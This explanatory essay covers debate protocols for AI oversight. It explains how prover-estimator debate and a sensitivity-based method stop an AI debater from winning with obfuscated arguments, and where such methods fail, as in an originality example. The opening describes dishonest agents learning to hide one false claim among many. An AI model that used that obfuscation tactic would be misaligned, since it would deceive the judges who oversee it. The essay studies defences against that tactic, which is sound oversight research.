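Suppose an agent argues that a program is safe by listing 1,000 sub-claims, one of which is false. Neither the agent nor the critic knows which one. The critic can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and if the judge checks one sub-claim at random, it will be true 99.9% of the time. If the judge accepts any argument in which the critic can't find the mistake, dishonest agents will learn to write arguments like this. If the judge rejects all such arguments, honest agents with long arguments will lose too.

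*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's task. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into sub-claims. The estimator, Bob, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a sub-claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

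In the program example, Bob could give each of the 1,000 sub-claims a probability of 99.9%. If all of them must be true and he treats them as independent, the argument has only a 37% chance of being right. To save it, Alice would have to show that one of Bob's probabilities is too low, but she knows no more about the sub-claims than he does. Neither of them can find the mistake, so she loses. By the main theorem, Bob can always respond this way, on average, with effort comparable to Alice's.

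The drawback is that an honest Alice with a fragile argument loses as well. To win, she needs an argument that is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims don't much affect the conclusion. Safety doesn't depend on this condition, but usefulness does, since the method rejects correct arguments that fail it. (An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected it.)

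Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler method that works for the same class of problems. In their example, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because two thirds of the published papers support it, when a simple majority would be enough. If the assumption isn't justified, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones that she has misrepresented. Bob picks a random paper from her two thirds, so his chance of catching a lie is

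$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her. A single lie would reverse the result, so Bob would have to check all 50. The rules let him object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

Suppose the argument has three levels, and each paper's reliability depends on a similar vote among 99 others. Bob's chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1 in 64. About 300 repetitions would give him a 99% chance of catching a lie, even though the bottom level has almost a million claims. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question, not just on average.

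A research report that draws on many partly independent sources might suit this method well. Originality is about the worst case for it. To show that a novel is original, Alice has to claim, for each of the ten million books in the library, that the novel doesn't copy it. One false claim is enough to make the conclusion wrong, so Bob's chance of catching a plagiarist with one random check is one in ten million. If he objects that the argument is too sensitive, an honest author loses too. In the oracle game, the chance is one in $2^{80}$, the same as for a random check.

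Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better for a given problem if it can only ask a human judge questions and use the answers. A better method would have to exploit some structure in how people reach those answers. An index of plots might provide such structure for novels, but Christiano designed the oracle game to have none.
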